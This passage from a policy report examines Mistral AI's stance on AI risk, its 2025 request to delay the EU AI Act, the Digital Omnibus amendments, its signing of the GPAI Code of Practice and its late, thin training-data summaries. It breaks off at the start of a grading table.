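Mensch was sceptical about extreme risks before Mistral signed. In an interview with the investor Elad Gil, he called the discussion of existential risk ill-defined and said there was little scientific evidence for it, including for the claim that language models could help people make biological weapons. In April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, Business Insider quoted him as saying that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God" and that, as an atheist, he did not believe in AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can).

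His position has not softened since. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, he told Le Monde and France Inter radio that warnings from American AI executives were "mostly distraction tactics" and that extreme risks were "still science fiction". He thought the real near-term danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote. PulseAugur's *Mistral AI CEO slams US rivals' 'fear marketing' on AI regulation* summarises a franceinfo report in which he accused American competitors of using fear to win regulation that would protect their dominance. When American executives warned in September that AI could threaten human existence, he dismissed the argument as self-serving.

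A commercial motive is a reason to examine his rivals' proposals carefully, but it does not mean the risks are imaginary. He is also willing to talk with people who disagree with him. Ifri's *AI and Systemic Risks* announces a public dialogue between him and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the best-known scientists warning about AI.

Mensch does take some large-scale dangers seriously. In May 2026 he spoke to the French National Assembly about Mythos, an Anthropic model that early analysis had found capable of autonomous cyberattacks. He said France could not let such a model scan its military's source code, because this would create an "irreparable dependency", as The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026) reports. His main concern was who controls the technology, but a foreign model that reads military code is worrying partly because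 it may be very good at finding flaws in it.

A company can write a safety framework without believing that AI could wipe out humanity. The Seoul commitments cover severe risks and leave companies to identify them, and cyberattacks are among the most common choices. Mensch's fear about mass influence on opinion would also fit, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include harmful manipulation in their frameworks. Mistral could cover the risks its chief executive considers real and leave out the ones he regards as science fiction. Critics would probably object to the omissions, but they would have a written framework to assess.

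Mistral does not appear to have explained why it missed the deadline. Its small size may have been part of the reason at first, since it hired its hundredth employee only in September 2024, four months after Seoul, but it now has more than 1,000 employees, so size is a poor explanation today. It may also think the Code's Safety and Security Framework has replaced the promise, although that document is mainly for the AI Office. If Mistral has replaced its plan for a public framework with something else, then under the Seoul commitments it should say so publicly and explain why.

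## Why did Mistral ask for a two-year delay in July 2025, and what came of it?

On 3 July 2025, Arthur Mensch and dozens of other business leaders asked the European Commission to delay the AI Act's main duties by two years. The request included the duties for GPAI models, which were due to start 30 days later. The signatories argued that companies still lacked the standards and guidance they needed to comply. The Commission refused the next day. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months, depending on the system. The duties for GPAI models had started on time and stayed in force.

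### Who organised and signed the letter

The letter came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition that more than 60 European companies launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 to speed up the use of AI in industry. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, leads the coalition. It was also an investor in Mistral, one of the letter's best-known signatories, and had led its €600 million funding round in June 2024.

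The chief executives of Airbus, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and TotalEnergies signed the letter, along with the head of ASML, which became Mistral's main investor two months later. Reports differ on how many signed. The Financial Times counted 44 companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025), while RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* lists 50 organisations. The copy on the EU AI Champions Initiative's website now has 58 names, apparently because more people signed after publication.

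There is no public evidence that Mistral led the campaign, although several headlines named it first or second. Mensch appears in an alphabetical list between the heads of Mirakl and OLX, and no report describes Mistral as drafting the letter or recruiting signatories. The signatories mention "detailed proposals" that they had developed for the Commission, but not who wrote them. In 2023, by contrast, Mistral's adviser Cédric O helped initiate the open letter against Parliament's version of the Act.

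Mensch chose to sign the letter. SAP and Spotify belonged to the initiative but did not sign, according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025). Mensch does not appear to have published his reasons, so the letter is the best evidence of why Mistral wanted a delay.

### What a "clock-stop" would have postponed

A clock-stop delays the start of duties without changing them. The signatories also wanted the EU to simplify the rules during the two years, so companies might never have had to meet some duties in their original form.

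Some coverage mentioned only part of the request. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral Ask EU to Delay Start of AI Act Rules* (2025), for example, described it as a delay for rules on the most powerful models. The letter asked to delay both the high-risk duties due in August 2026 and the duties due in August 2025 for all GPAI models, including smaller ones.

For Mistral, the second part mattered more. Models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply, so a delay would mainly have helped with new ones. Mistral could have released Large 3 in December 2025 and Large 4 in October 2026 without a legal duty to adopt a copyright policy or publish a summary of the training data. If Large 4 is above the systemic-risk threshold, Mistral could also have released it without a legal duty to assess and reduce severe risks.

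The high-risk duties fall mostly on companies that build or use AI products, including many of Mistral's customers. Mensch had said in 2023 that he wanted binding rules for such products. By signing the letter, he asked the EU to postpone those rules too.

The request to delay the rules for GPAI models had little chance of succeeding in time, because Parliament and the Council would have had to amend the Act within 30 days. The law that postponed the high-risk duties took eight months, even though legislators were working against a deadline.

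### The case about missing standards

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust but does not specify what tests a recruitment tool or a credit-scoring program must pass. European standards bodies are supposed to supply that detail. Without a standard, a company must decide for itself what "accurate" means and risk the regulator disagreeing.

The standards were very late. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance wrote in a separate letter, *Help Europe Lead in AI*, that standards bodies had published only 15 of the 45 technical standards the Act needed, and that nearly half would probably not be ready by August 2026. Only eight of the 27 member states had named their market supervisors. The alliance had supported rules for foundation models in 2023, so it was not hostile to the Act as such. It argued that missing standards hurt small firms most because they cannot afford the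 lawyers and compliance teams that help large companies manage uncertainty. But it asked to delay only the high-risk duties, until August 2027 at the earliest and at least six months after the standards and other tools were ready.

Hugo Weber of the French software company Mirakl, who signed the July letter, gave similarly practical reasons. In Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025), he said he was "comfortable with 90% of the AI Act" but objected that nobody could define the "substantial modification" that turns a user of an AI system into its legal provider, and that regulators in 27 countries would interpret the Act differently. Neither objection gives much reason to delay the duties of model developers, because only the Commission supervises them.

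Weber also worried that American developers might pull their models out of Europe if the rules were too strict. Mistral sells a European alternative to those models and might have gained if they were withdrawn, so the signatories did not all have the same interests.

On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individuals published a reply, EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). Besides EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, the signatories included Amnesty International, the European consumer organisation BEUC and several law professors. They argued that companies were "mainly responsible" for the late standards, because industry dominated the committees writing them, and should not benefit from the standards being late.

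If that is true, it is a good reason to distrust the companies that sat on those committees, but a weaker reason to hold a ten-person firm to requirements that nobody has spelled out. It also does not explain why most governments had failed to name a supervisor. The groups instead wanted the Commission to focus on implementing the Act, and complained that it had not even set up the advisory forum through which the law gives civil society a say.

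EDRi and its co-signatories had a stronger case when they asked for evidence. They wanted a full impact assessment and a public consultation before any change. The business leaders had warned that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" regulation put Europe's competitiveness at risk, but they did not identify which rules overlapped or estimate what compliance would cost. EDRi and its co-signatories also pointed to an earlier "simplification" package on corporate sustainability, which in their view had gone well beyond cutting paperwork and gutted the rules.

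### The case about GPAI duties

The business leaders had one specific complaint about the GPAI rules. Companies would have to comply from August, and the Code of Practice that was meant to help them had not come out. (The Decoder also attributes to them the view that the Code went further than the law, but the published letter does not contain this.)

The complaint had some merit. The AI Office was supposed to publish the Code in early May, according to Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI*. It published the Code on 10 July, a week after the letter and 23 days before the duties began.

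The most detailed reply came from Laura Caroli, a former adviser to Brando Benifei, who had co-led Parliament's work on the Act, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) noted that the duties are in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act rather than the Code, and that companies had been able to read those articles for a year. The Code was also nearly finished. Developers saw an overview of the final text on the day the business leaders published their letter, and had already discussed feasibility in workshops closed to civil society.

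Caroli and Uuk somewhat understate how much developers needed the Code. A company can write a copyright policy from the text of the Act, but the systemic-risk duties are much vaguer, so a developer of a very large model had good reason to want to know what the AI Office would accept. Still, the Code being two months late does not justify a two-year delay. The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026, which gave developers more than a year with the finished Code.

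The strictest duties also applied to only a few companies, and Caroli and Uuk note that many of these had already published safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments. Mistral had not published one, so if one of its new models crossed the systemic-risk threshold, it may have had more work to do than its larger competitors. That could be a reason it wanted more time, though Mistral has never said so.

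### The Commission's refusal

The Decoder reported that the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told Reuters on 4 July, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." ActuIA's *Stop the Clock* adds that the Commission considered itself bound by the dates in the law.

The refusal left open a possible delay for high-risk systems. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had said she would decide by the end of August whether to seek a pause if standards and guidelines were not ready, according to RCR Wireless. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission was ruling out a general grace period "at this stage".

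Governments had been asking for a delay before the business leaders did. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports that Poland raised a possible pause at a meeting of ministers on 5 June, and that the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years. The signatories welcomed these "recent discussions" in their letter, which added the support of some very large employers to an existing campaign. It is therefore hard to credit them, let alone Mistral, with what followed.

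### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, according to White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules*. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

| Duties | Original start | Start if the EU had granted a two-year delay | Start under the omnibus |
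|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI models | 2 August 2025 | August 2027 | 2 August 2025 (unchanged) |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | August 2029 | 2 August 2028 |

The July letter does not mention the duties in the last row, but the initiative told reporters it wanted them delayed too, according to Silicon Canals.

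Parliament and the Council accepted the argument about standards. In the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the omnibus's formal title, they attribute the new dates to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. They give no comparable reason for delaying the GPAI duties, which had already applied for almost a year.

The delay for high-risk systems will last longer for some products than the table suggests. A high-risk system that is on the market before the new date is exempt unless its maker significantly changes the design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the ten-person company with the biased recruitment software starts selling it in the summer of 2027, it can sell the same version to private employers indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original dates, it would have had to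 meet them before it started selling.

Mistral has had to comply with the GPAI rules for every new model since August 2025. The EU is therefore applying duties to model developers more than two years before most of the duties for high-risk products take effect, the reverse of what Mensch had argued for in 2023.

The omnibus affects Mistral in some smaller ways:

- **Supervision.** The AI Office becomes the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model. If Mistral makes a chatbot from a Mistral model, it will normally answer to one authority in Brussels and not to national regulators. A different company that builds on the same model remains under national supervision.
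- **Codes of practice.** The Commission loses the power to approve a code through a formal implementing act. The recitals also confirm that codes give signatories no presumption of conformity.
- **Bias testing.** Model developers may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Mistral could use such data to look for the fault that affected the recruitment software, but the omnibus does not oblige it to look.
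- **Marking of AI-generated content.** Companies whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 got four extra months, until 2 December, to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial.
- **New bans.** Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban can also cover a general system if such output is foreseeable and the provider has no adequate safeguards.

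Mistral is too big to qualify for the omnibus's relief for medium-sized companies. The law firm Orrick puts the limit at fewer than 750 employees, and Mistral has more than 1,000.

### What France and Mistral wanted from the omnibus

France backed a delay the day before the Commission published its proposal. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, complained that the Act "now comes with too many uncertainties" and that Europe could not risk slowing its companies down while the United States and China were ahead (Armangau and Genovese, 2025, *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules*). Germany took the same position. Spain and the Netherlands objected that a delay would weaken safeguards before they had been tried, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*.

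France asked for a shorter and narrower delay than Mensch had, seeking 12 months instead of two years, and only for high-risk systems. In November 2023 the French government had taken a position on foundation models very close to Mistral's, but it does not appear to have publicly asked to delay the GPAI duties during the omnibus debate. Those duties had already been in force for three months, and Mistral had committed to the Code in July, so there may have been little left to ask for.

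Mistral does not appear to have taken a public position on the omnibus itself, though Cédric O, speaking for himself, has regretted the delay to the high-risk rules. The company came closest in an undated policy playbook, *European AI*, where it urges the EU to use the "current momentum for simplification". The playbook cites a Eurostat release from December 2025, so Mistral must have finished it after the Commission's proposal. It is more specific than the July letter about which rules overlap. For example, Mistral complains that a firm may have to report the same incident under separate laws on data protection, cybersecurity and product security, and proposes a single EU platform with common forms and deadlines.

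Mistral asks the EU to clarify the AI Act's documentation requirements and "define systemic-risk thresholds" for GPAI models. The Act already contains such a threshold, and Mistral does not say in this passage whether it wants a different number or a different kind of test. It also wants GPAI developers to have access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

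Its most far-reaching proposal is that no new digital rule should apply until the necessary standards and guidelines are available. This would make the July letter's argument a permanent principle. Companies would not have to guess what the law requires, but anyone able to delay a standards committee could also delay the law. Official European standards for GPAI models did not exist when the duties for those models began, so on a strict reading Mistral's principle would have prevented those duties from taking effect then.

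## What did Mistral sign in the Code of Practice, and why?

Mistral committed to the Code no later than 11 July 2025, a day after its publication and about a week after Mensch had asked for a two-year delay. It apparently signed all three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Ten of the Code's twelve commitments apply only to models with systemic risk, so how much work Mistral took on depends on whether it has such a model. The company does not appear to have explained its decision publicly, so any account of its motives is largely inference.

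### The signature and the Commission's list

OpenAI announced on 11 July that it intended to sign the code. MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes OpenAI as the second leading AI company to agree, after Mistral. Mistral's own wording does not appear to be public.

Companies signed by sending a form to the AI Office. A provider that signs signals its "intent to adhere" to the Code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission published its first list of signatories on 1 August, the day before the GPAI duties began. Kroet (2025) reported that the list included 26 companies, including Mistral.

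Companies could opt out of individual chapters, as MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) explains. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists it separately. Mistral is on the main list, with no note that it signed only some chapters. The Commission does not confirm which chapters each company signed, but it is fairly safe to conclude that Mistral signed all three.

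The European Commission's main list had 28 names in April 2026, when it still included several very small firms, and 21 in September. The reason for the drop is unclear. Mistral is on both versions.

### Who wrote the Code

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with contributions from over 1,000 participants, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (European Commission, 2025). The AI Office organised the process. Developers, academics, rightsholders, campaign groups and representatives of national governments took part, according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

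Nine of the thirteen experts led the work on the safety chapter. They included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who takes seriously the extreme risks that Mensch calls science fiction.

The first draft of the Code came out in November 2024 with an initial list of systemic risks. MLex's *AI model providers get initial list of systemic risks* named Mistral, Meta and Anthropic as examples of the companies concerned. The third draft followed on 11 March 2025, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gave participants until 30 March to comment.

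Mistral may well have commented on the drafts, as Google says it did, but no submission from Mistral appears to be public. Without one, or a record of the closed workshops for developers, outsiders cannot trace any change in the Code to Mistral.

There is not much evidence of French influence either. Nothing public from the drafting period resembles the joint non-paper. The French Senate sent the Commission an opinion on how the Code was being set up and on the template for training-data summaries, but the Senate does not speak for the government, and some of its members had criticised Mistral's lobbying in 2023. The European Commission (2025) replied to the opinion on 18 August, after Mistral had signed.

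Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, who led the European Parliament's monitoring of the AI Act, approved the final Code as a "compromise that retains core protections" despite intense lobbying, according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025).

### The documentation form

Under the transparency chapter, a signatory fills in a standard Model Documentation Form for each model before release. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists its contents: the model's architecture and size, its licence and intended uses, how the developer trained it, where the data came from, what the developer did about bias in the data, and how much computing and energy it used. The signatory must keep the form up to date and store it for at least ten years.

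The AI Office can ask for the form at any time. A company that builds on the model can request the documentation it needs, and should normally get it within 14 days.

The chapter has the same open-source exemption as the Act, so Mistral probably has to fill in the form for Large 4 but not for Large 3, unless Large 3 has systemic risk. The form for Large 4 would include the amount of compute used to train it, which outsiders don't know, and the AI Office could use that figure to check whether the model has passed 10^25 FLOP.

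### The copyright measures

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) applies to both open and closed models. It calls for signatories to describe their copyright policy in a single document and make someone responsible for it.

Most of the measures concern web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. A signatory's crawlers must not bypass paywalls, and they must skip websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. They must also obey robots.txt, a file that website owners use to mark pages crawlers should not visit.

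Rightsholders can also refuse permission in other machine-readable ways, such as in an image's metadata. Signatories have to respect these methods only if a standards body has adopted them or they are widely used and generally agreed. NEMO's *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission* criticises such conditions on behalf of European museums because they made protection depend on agreements that did not yet exist.

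A signatory must also take proportionate technical steps to stop its models from reproducing protected training material unlawfully. It must ban infringing uses in its terms for a closed model, or warn users against them in the documentation for an open-source model. It must name a contact for rightsholders and deal with their complaints.

Following the copyright chapter does not prove that a company complies with copyright law, which is for the courts to decide. The crawler measures cover only crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run on its behalf. They would not apply if Mistral obtained a dataset that someone else had collected, although copyright law still would.

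Mistral has promised to follow the opt-out system behind the chapter, but its chief executive, Mensch, would like to change it. He has described the system as unworkable in practice. In a Financial Times article that ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* summarises, he proposed a levy to fund the cultural sector.

### The safety chapter, step by step

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out a process that a developer completes before releasing a model with systemic risk and repeats when circumstances change.

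1. The developer writes a Safety and Security Framework. This defines measurable levels of risk, called tiers, and the safeguards each tier requires. It estimates when the developer's models will reach the next tier, and explains whether governments or other outsiders influence release decisions. The developer must finish it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release.
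2. It identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: helping people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; humans losing control of a model; enabling large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.
3. It evaluates the model using at least state-of-the-art methods, including open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour. It then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is.
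4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, allowing a safety margin for anything the tests may have missed. It can proceed only if they are.
5. If they are not, it adds safeguards, restricts the model or holds it back, and then assesses the risks again.
6. It sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time of release. The report contains the reasons for considering the risks acceptable, the test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the developer acts in good faith and supplies an interim report.
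7. It reports serious incidents. The deadline is two days after learning that the model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, such as harm to health or property.

The fifth step is the hardest for a developer that publishes its weights. If Large 4 has systemic risk, Mistral cannot rely on the model's 96.6% refusal rate alone, because the chapter requires safeguards that hold up when someone retrains the model to remove them. Mistral would have to show that the retrained model still posed an acceptable risk of cyberattack, or that something else kept the risk down. The chapter does not prohibit open release, and it mentions holding back the weights at first as a possible safeguard, which Mistral did for 23 days with Large 4.

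The security requirements are lighter for developers of open models, who must protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish them. A model is exempt from these requirements altogether if it is less capable than another model that anyone can download. Mistral might have been able to claim this exemption, since several Chinese open models beat the Large 4 preview on a general index, but Large 4's lead in one cybersecurity test would have complicated the argument.

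The Code also restores some of the independent scrutiny that was in the tiered compromise of October 2023 but not in the final Act. A signatory that uses no independent evaluators before release must explain why it met the conditions for not using them. After release, it must normally give independent evaluators free access, including to the model version with the fewest safeguards.

### What the public gets to see

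| Information | What the AI Office receives | What the signatory must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | The form, on request | Nothing, though the Code encourages publication |
| Copyright policy | No routine submission | Nothing, though the Code encourages a summary |
| Web crawlers and the contact for rightsholders | The public information | How the crawlers work and whom to contact |
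| Safety and Security Framework | The unredacted text, within five business days of its completion | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model Report | The full report, apart from any redactions that national security law requires | A summary, on the same condition |
| Serious incidents | Reports within the deadlines | Nothing |

The condition for publishing the two safety summaries leaves a lot to the signatory's judgement. A signatory can leave out sensitive commercial information, and it does not need to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. The absence of a summary therefore does not show that Mistral has no Framework.

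The Framework covers much of what Mistral promised in Seoul to publish, including thresholds, safeguards and when it would withhold a model. If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, it should already have written most of that material and given it to the AI Office. Publishing a version would then take little extra work.

### If Mistral has no model with systemic risk

The safety chapter defines a "model" as a GPAI model with systemic risk, so it imposes no obligations on a developer that has no such model and is not about to release one. If all of Mistral's models are below the systemic-risk threshold, the company can sign the chapter without writing a Framework. Only the transparency and copyright commitments would apply to its closed models, and only the copyright one to its open-source models. Because Mistral signed, the safety chapter would apply to its first model with systemic risk.

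The Code makes allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises and for "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger. These companies can provide less detail in the Model Report if they lack the staff, ask the AI Office for help in giving evaluators access, and have one board member oversee risk instead of the committee a larger company would normally have. The copyright measures also take a company's size into account. Mistral may have qualified for some of this relief when it signed, but it has since outgrown the limit for small mid-caps.

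### Why did Mistral sign?

The Commission offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways would have. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were also expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warned that companies that stayed out might face more scrutiny. NEMO adds that signatories had a one-year grace period if they acted in good faith, but this mattered less because the Commission could not fine anyone during that year.

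Mistral's statements show that it cares about legal certainty. In its policy playbook, it complains of "legal uncertainty that complicates contracts and customer relationships". Mensch also signed the July letter objecting that the Code was not yet available. Neither document gives legal certainty as a reason for signing the Code, so that motive is an inference, though a strong one.

Mistral may also have wanted to reassure customers. Governments, banks and other regulated buyers have good reason to prefer a supplier with a recognised way of showing that it follows the law. Luxembourg's prime minister and several ministers, including the defence minister, signed a partnership with Mistral on 17 June 2025 (Government of Luxembourg, *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership*, 2025). But that was three weeks before the Code came out, and no known contract required Mistral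 to sign the Code. In the playbook, Mistral says it wants Europe to create more demand for European AI, but it does not say the Code would help. Refusing to sign would also have been awkward for a company that advertises itself as the European alternative, particularly once OpenAI had agreed.

A third explanation is that the final text was easier to accept than the drafts. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* says the Code came closer to supporting innovation "than where it began". The chair and vice-chair of the copyright group called their part of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* simpler and clearer than the first two versions, although a simpler text may not demand less. The split that most favours smaller developers was already in that March draft. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* noted that only two of the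 draft's commitments applied to all GPAI developers, the same number as in the final Code. Mistral does not appear to have said which draft provisions it disliked, or whether any change persuaded it to sign.

Judging by the Code and the Act, signing also required little work from Mistral at the time. Mistral had until August 2027 to bring its existing models into compliance, and the safety chapter would require work only if a new model had systemic risk. But if Mistral had only wanted to minimize its work, it could have opted out of the safety chapter. Perhaps it expected to need the chapter later, or thought that a partial signature would look bad.

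The most convincing explanation is that signing was legally convenient and added little extra burden. The Code helps companies meet their existing duties "without creating new ones", in words quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. Mistral had to comply with the Act whether it signed or not, so refusing would have spared it little work and left it to devise its own way of proving compliance. The benefits with customers probably helped, but there is less evidence that they were decisive.

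### Was it inconsistent to ask for a delay and then sign?

Mistral's request to postpone the Act was consistent with its later preparing to comply, since the Commission had already rejected a delay by the time Mistral committed to the Code. Google also signed while warning that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe.

The Code's publication also resolved the letter's specific complaint that guidance for GPAI developers was missing. Mistral accepted that guidance a week after the letter.

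However, Mistral's quick decision to sign weakens the case for a delay as long as two years. If developers had needed until August 2027 to prepare for the GPAI duties, Mistral would probably not have committed within about a day of seeing the finished Code. It may already have known from the overview of 3 July that it could accept the rules.

Mensch could reply that Mistral was better prepared than other companies, or that he mainly wanted more time for customers with high-risk products, whom the Code does not help. He could also say that signing only signalled an intention, and that the Commission could not enforce anything for another year. These answers are reasonable, but they support a shorter or narrower delay than he requested.

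### Is this the code France asked for in 2023?

The joint non-paper of November 2023 proposed codes of conduct for foundation-model developers. In 2025, the EU published a code of practice for much the same companies. The French government could claim some credit for the idea, but the two schemes work very differently.

| | Codes of conduct in the 2023 non-paper | The Code of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
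| Authors | Apparently industry, as a form of self-regulation, with a European body writing guidelines for model cards | Thirteen independent experts, in a process organised by the AI Office |
| Law beneath it | No binding duties for foundation models | Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act |
| Content | Mainly model cards describing capabilities, limits, intended uses and bias studies | Documentation, copyright and, for models with systemic risk, a full process for managing severe risks |
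| If a company breaks it | No sanctions at first; perhaps later, after systematic breaches | No penalty for breaking the Code itself, but fines for breaching the Act |
| If a company refuses to join | Unclear | The same legal duties, which the company must show it meets in another way |

The most important difference is that the Code accompanies a binding law. A developer that ignored the code of conduct proposed in the non-paper would have broken a promise, but one that ignores the Code of Practice may also be breaking the law, and the Commission can investigate and fine it.

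The Code is also much stricter for developers of the most capable models than the non-paper, which did not require them to set a limit on acceptable risk or to withhold a model that exceeded it.

For smaller open models, however, the 2023 non-paper would have given the public more information, because every developer would have published the results of its bias studies. The Code does not require Mistral to publish even the documentation forms it has to fill in. If Large 3 is below the threshold, a ten-person company using it for recruitment software would have been entitled to less information about bias in 2025 than France, Germany and Italy had proposed in 2023. But the non-paper offered no quick way to make Mistral supply that information.

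## What has Mistral done since signing the Code?

Since signing the Code, Mistral has put AI Act documents on its legal website and published training-data summaries for at least five models. It apparently published at least one of the summaries eight months late, and that summary leaves out details that the AI Office asks for in its template. Mistral took more visible precautions with Large 4, which it promotes for cyber-defence, than with Large 3 or Medium 3.5. The Commission began sending formal questions to AI developers in August 2026, but there is no public sign that it has opened a case against Mistral.

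### Which documents should be public?

Outsiders cannot judge Mistral's compliance just by looking for documents online, because the Act and the Code let it keep many of them private.

| Document | Does it have to be public? | What Mistral has published |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | No, the AI Office can ask for it | A download labelled "Last documentation" for Large 3 |
| Information for companies that build on a model | No, those companies can ask for it | Model cards |
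| Copyright policy | No, though the Code encourages a summary | A short description in its training summary |
| Crawler information and copyright contact | Yes, under the Code | A general description of its crawlers; the contact is unclear |
| Training summary | Yes, under the Act | Summaries for Large 3, Small 4 and three Ministral 3 models |
| Safety and Security Framework and Model Report | Only in summary, if necessary, and only for models with systemic risk | Nothing known |

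Mistral breaches the Act if it has not published a training summary for a model already subject to the Act's duties. The lack of a published Framework is not necessarily a breach, because Mistral may have no model with systemic risk or may have sent the Framework to the AI Office without publishing it.

Mistral appears to place Large 3 and Medium 3.5 in the lower tier, for general-purpose models without systemic risk. On the company's legal website, the *Mistral Large 3.0* page classifies Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model", and the *Mistral Medium 3.0* page does the same for Medium 3.5. Neither page adds "with systemic risk". However, the label also fits models in the higher tier, and the Commission does not appear to have confirmed it.

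### Late training summaries

The Commission published its template for training-data summaries on 24 July 2025 (PYMNTS, *EU Publishes Mandatory Template for Disclosing AI Training Data*, 2025). Mistral released Large 3 and the smaller Ministral 3 models on 2 December 2025, and from that day it was required to have a public summary for each model.

Mistral did not seem eager to publish summaries of its training data. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, from the same month, found no information on how Mistral acquired its data and quoted the company's help page: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." In early 2026, Génération-NT's *Les géants de l'IA défient l'Europe en cachant leurs données d'entraînement* named Mistral, Google and OpenAI among companies that had not published such summaries.

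In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reviewed five training data summaries in March, including one for the Swiss model Apertus, and gave four a passing grade. They argued that since small research teams had written summaries without much trouble, well-funded companies could too.

The summary for Ministral 3 3B, the smallest Ministral model, probably dates from 31 July 2026. *Ministral 3 3B* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, gives this date. Mistral dated the summary 31 July 2025, but this is almost certainly a typo, because the same document gives the model's release date as 2 December 2025.

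Mistral labelled the summary version 1. If there was no earlier version, the company broke the law for almost eight months and complied two days before the Commission gained the power to fine it. The date of Large 3's summary is less clear, because Mistral already offered a documentation file for that model in June 2026 that may have included the summary.

### What the summaries reveal

Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) puts the text used to train Ministral 3 at more than 10 trillion tokens and names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. A regional newspaper that wants to know whether Mistral trained the model on its articles can check whether Common Crawl contains its website. But finding the articles there would not show that Mistral trained on them, because developers usually filter the archive before using it.

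Mistral also collected pages with its own crawlers until July 2025. Mistral wrote "NA" where the template asks for the crawlers' names. A newspaper therefore cannot use this document to identify Mistral's visits in its website logs or to write a robots.txt rule that blocks only Mistral.

The template also asks for the most relevant domains the crawlers visited. Mistral instead described types of website, such as general-knowledge sites, academic and technical repositories, and government portals. The first group might include news sites, but a newspaper has no way to tell.

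Mistral disclosed more about its own customers and models. It said it had used data from people's interactions with its other products, unless they opted out, and text generated by Mistral Small 3.1 and Medium 3. It also bought artificial and human-written datasets from companies it did not name.

AIAL gave the summary 58% for transparency and 59% for usefulness, a C for both. Blankvoort and colleagues' *Methodology* (2026) defines a transparent summary as clear, accurate and consistent, and a useful one as helping readers understand the training process and act on the information. The section on crawled data scored only about 40% on each measure. The assessors also criticised Mistral for not providing a full list of the large public datasets it used. The European Commission says rightsholders will receive such a list.

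As of early December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* had graded 64 summaries. Mistral's five all received a C on both measures, which is fairly typical of large developers.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
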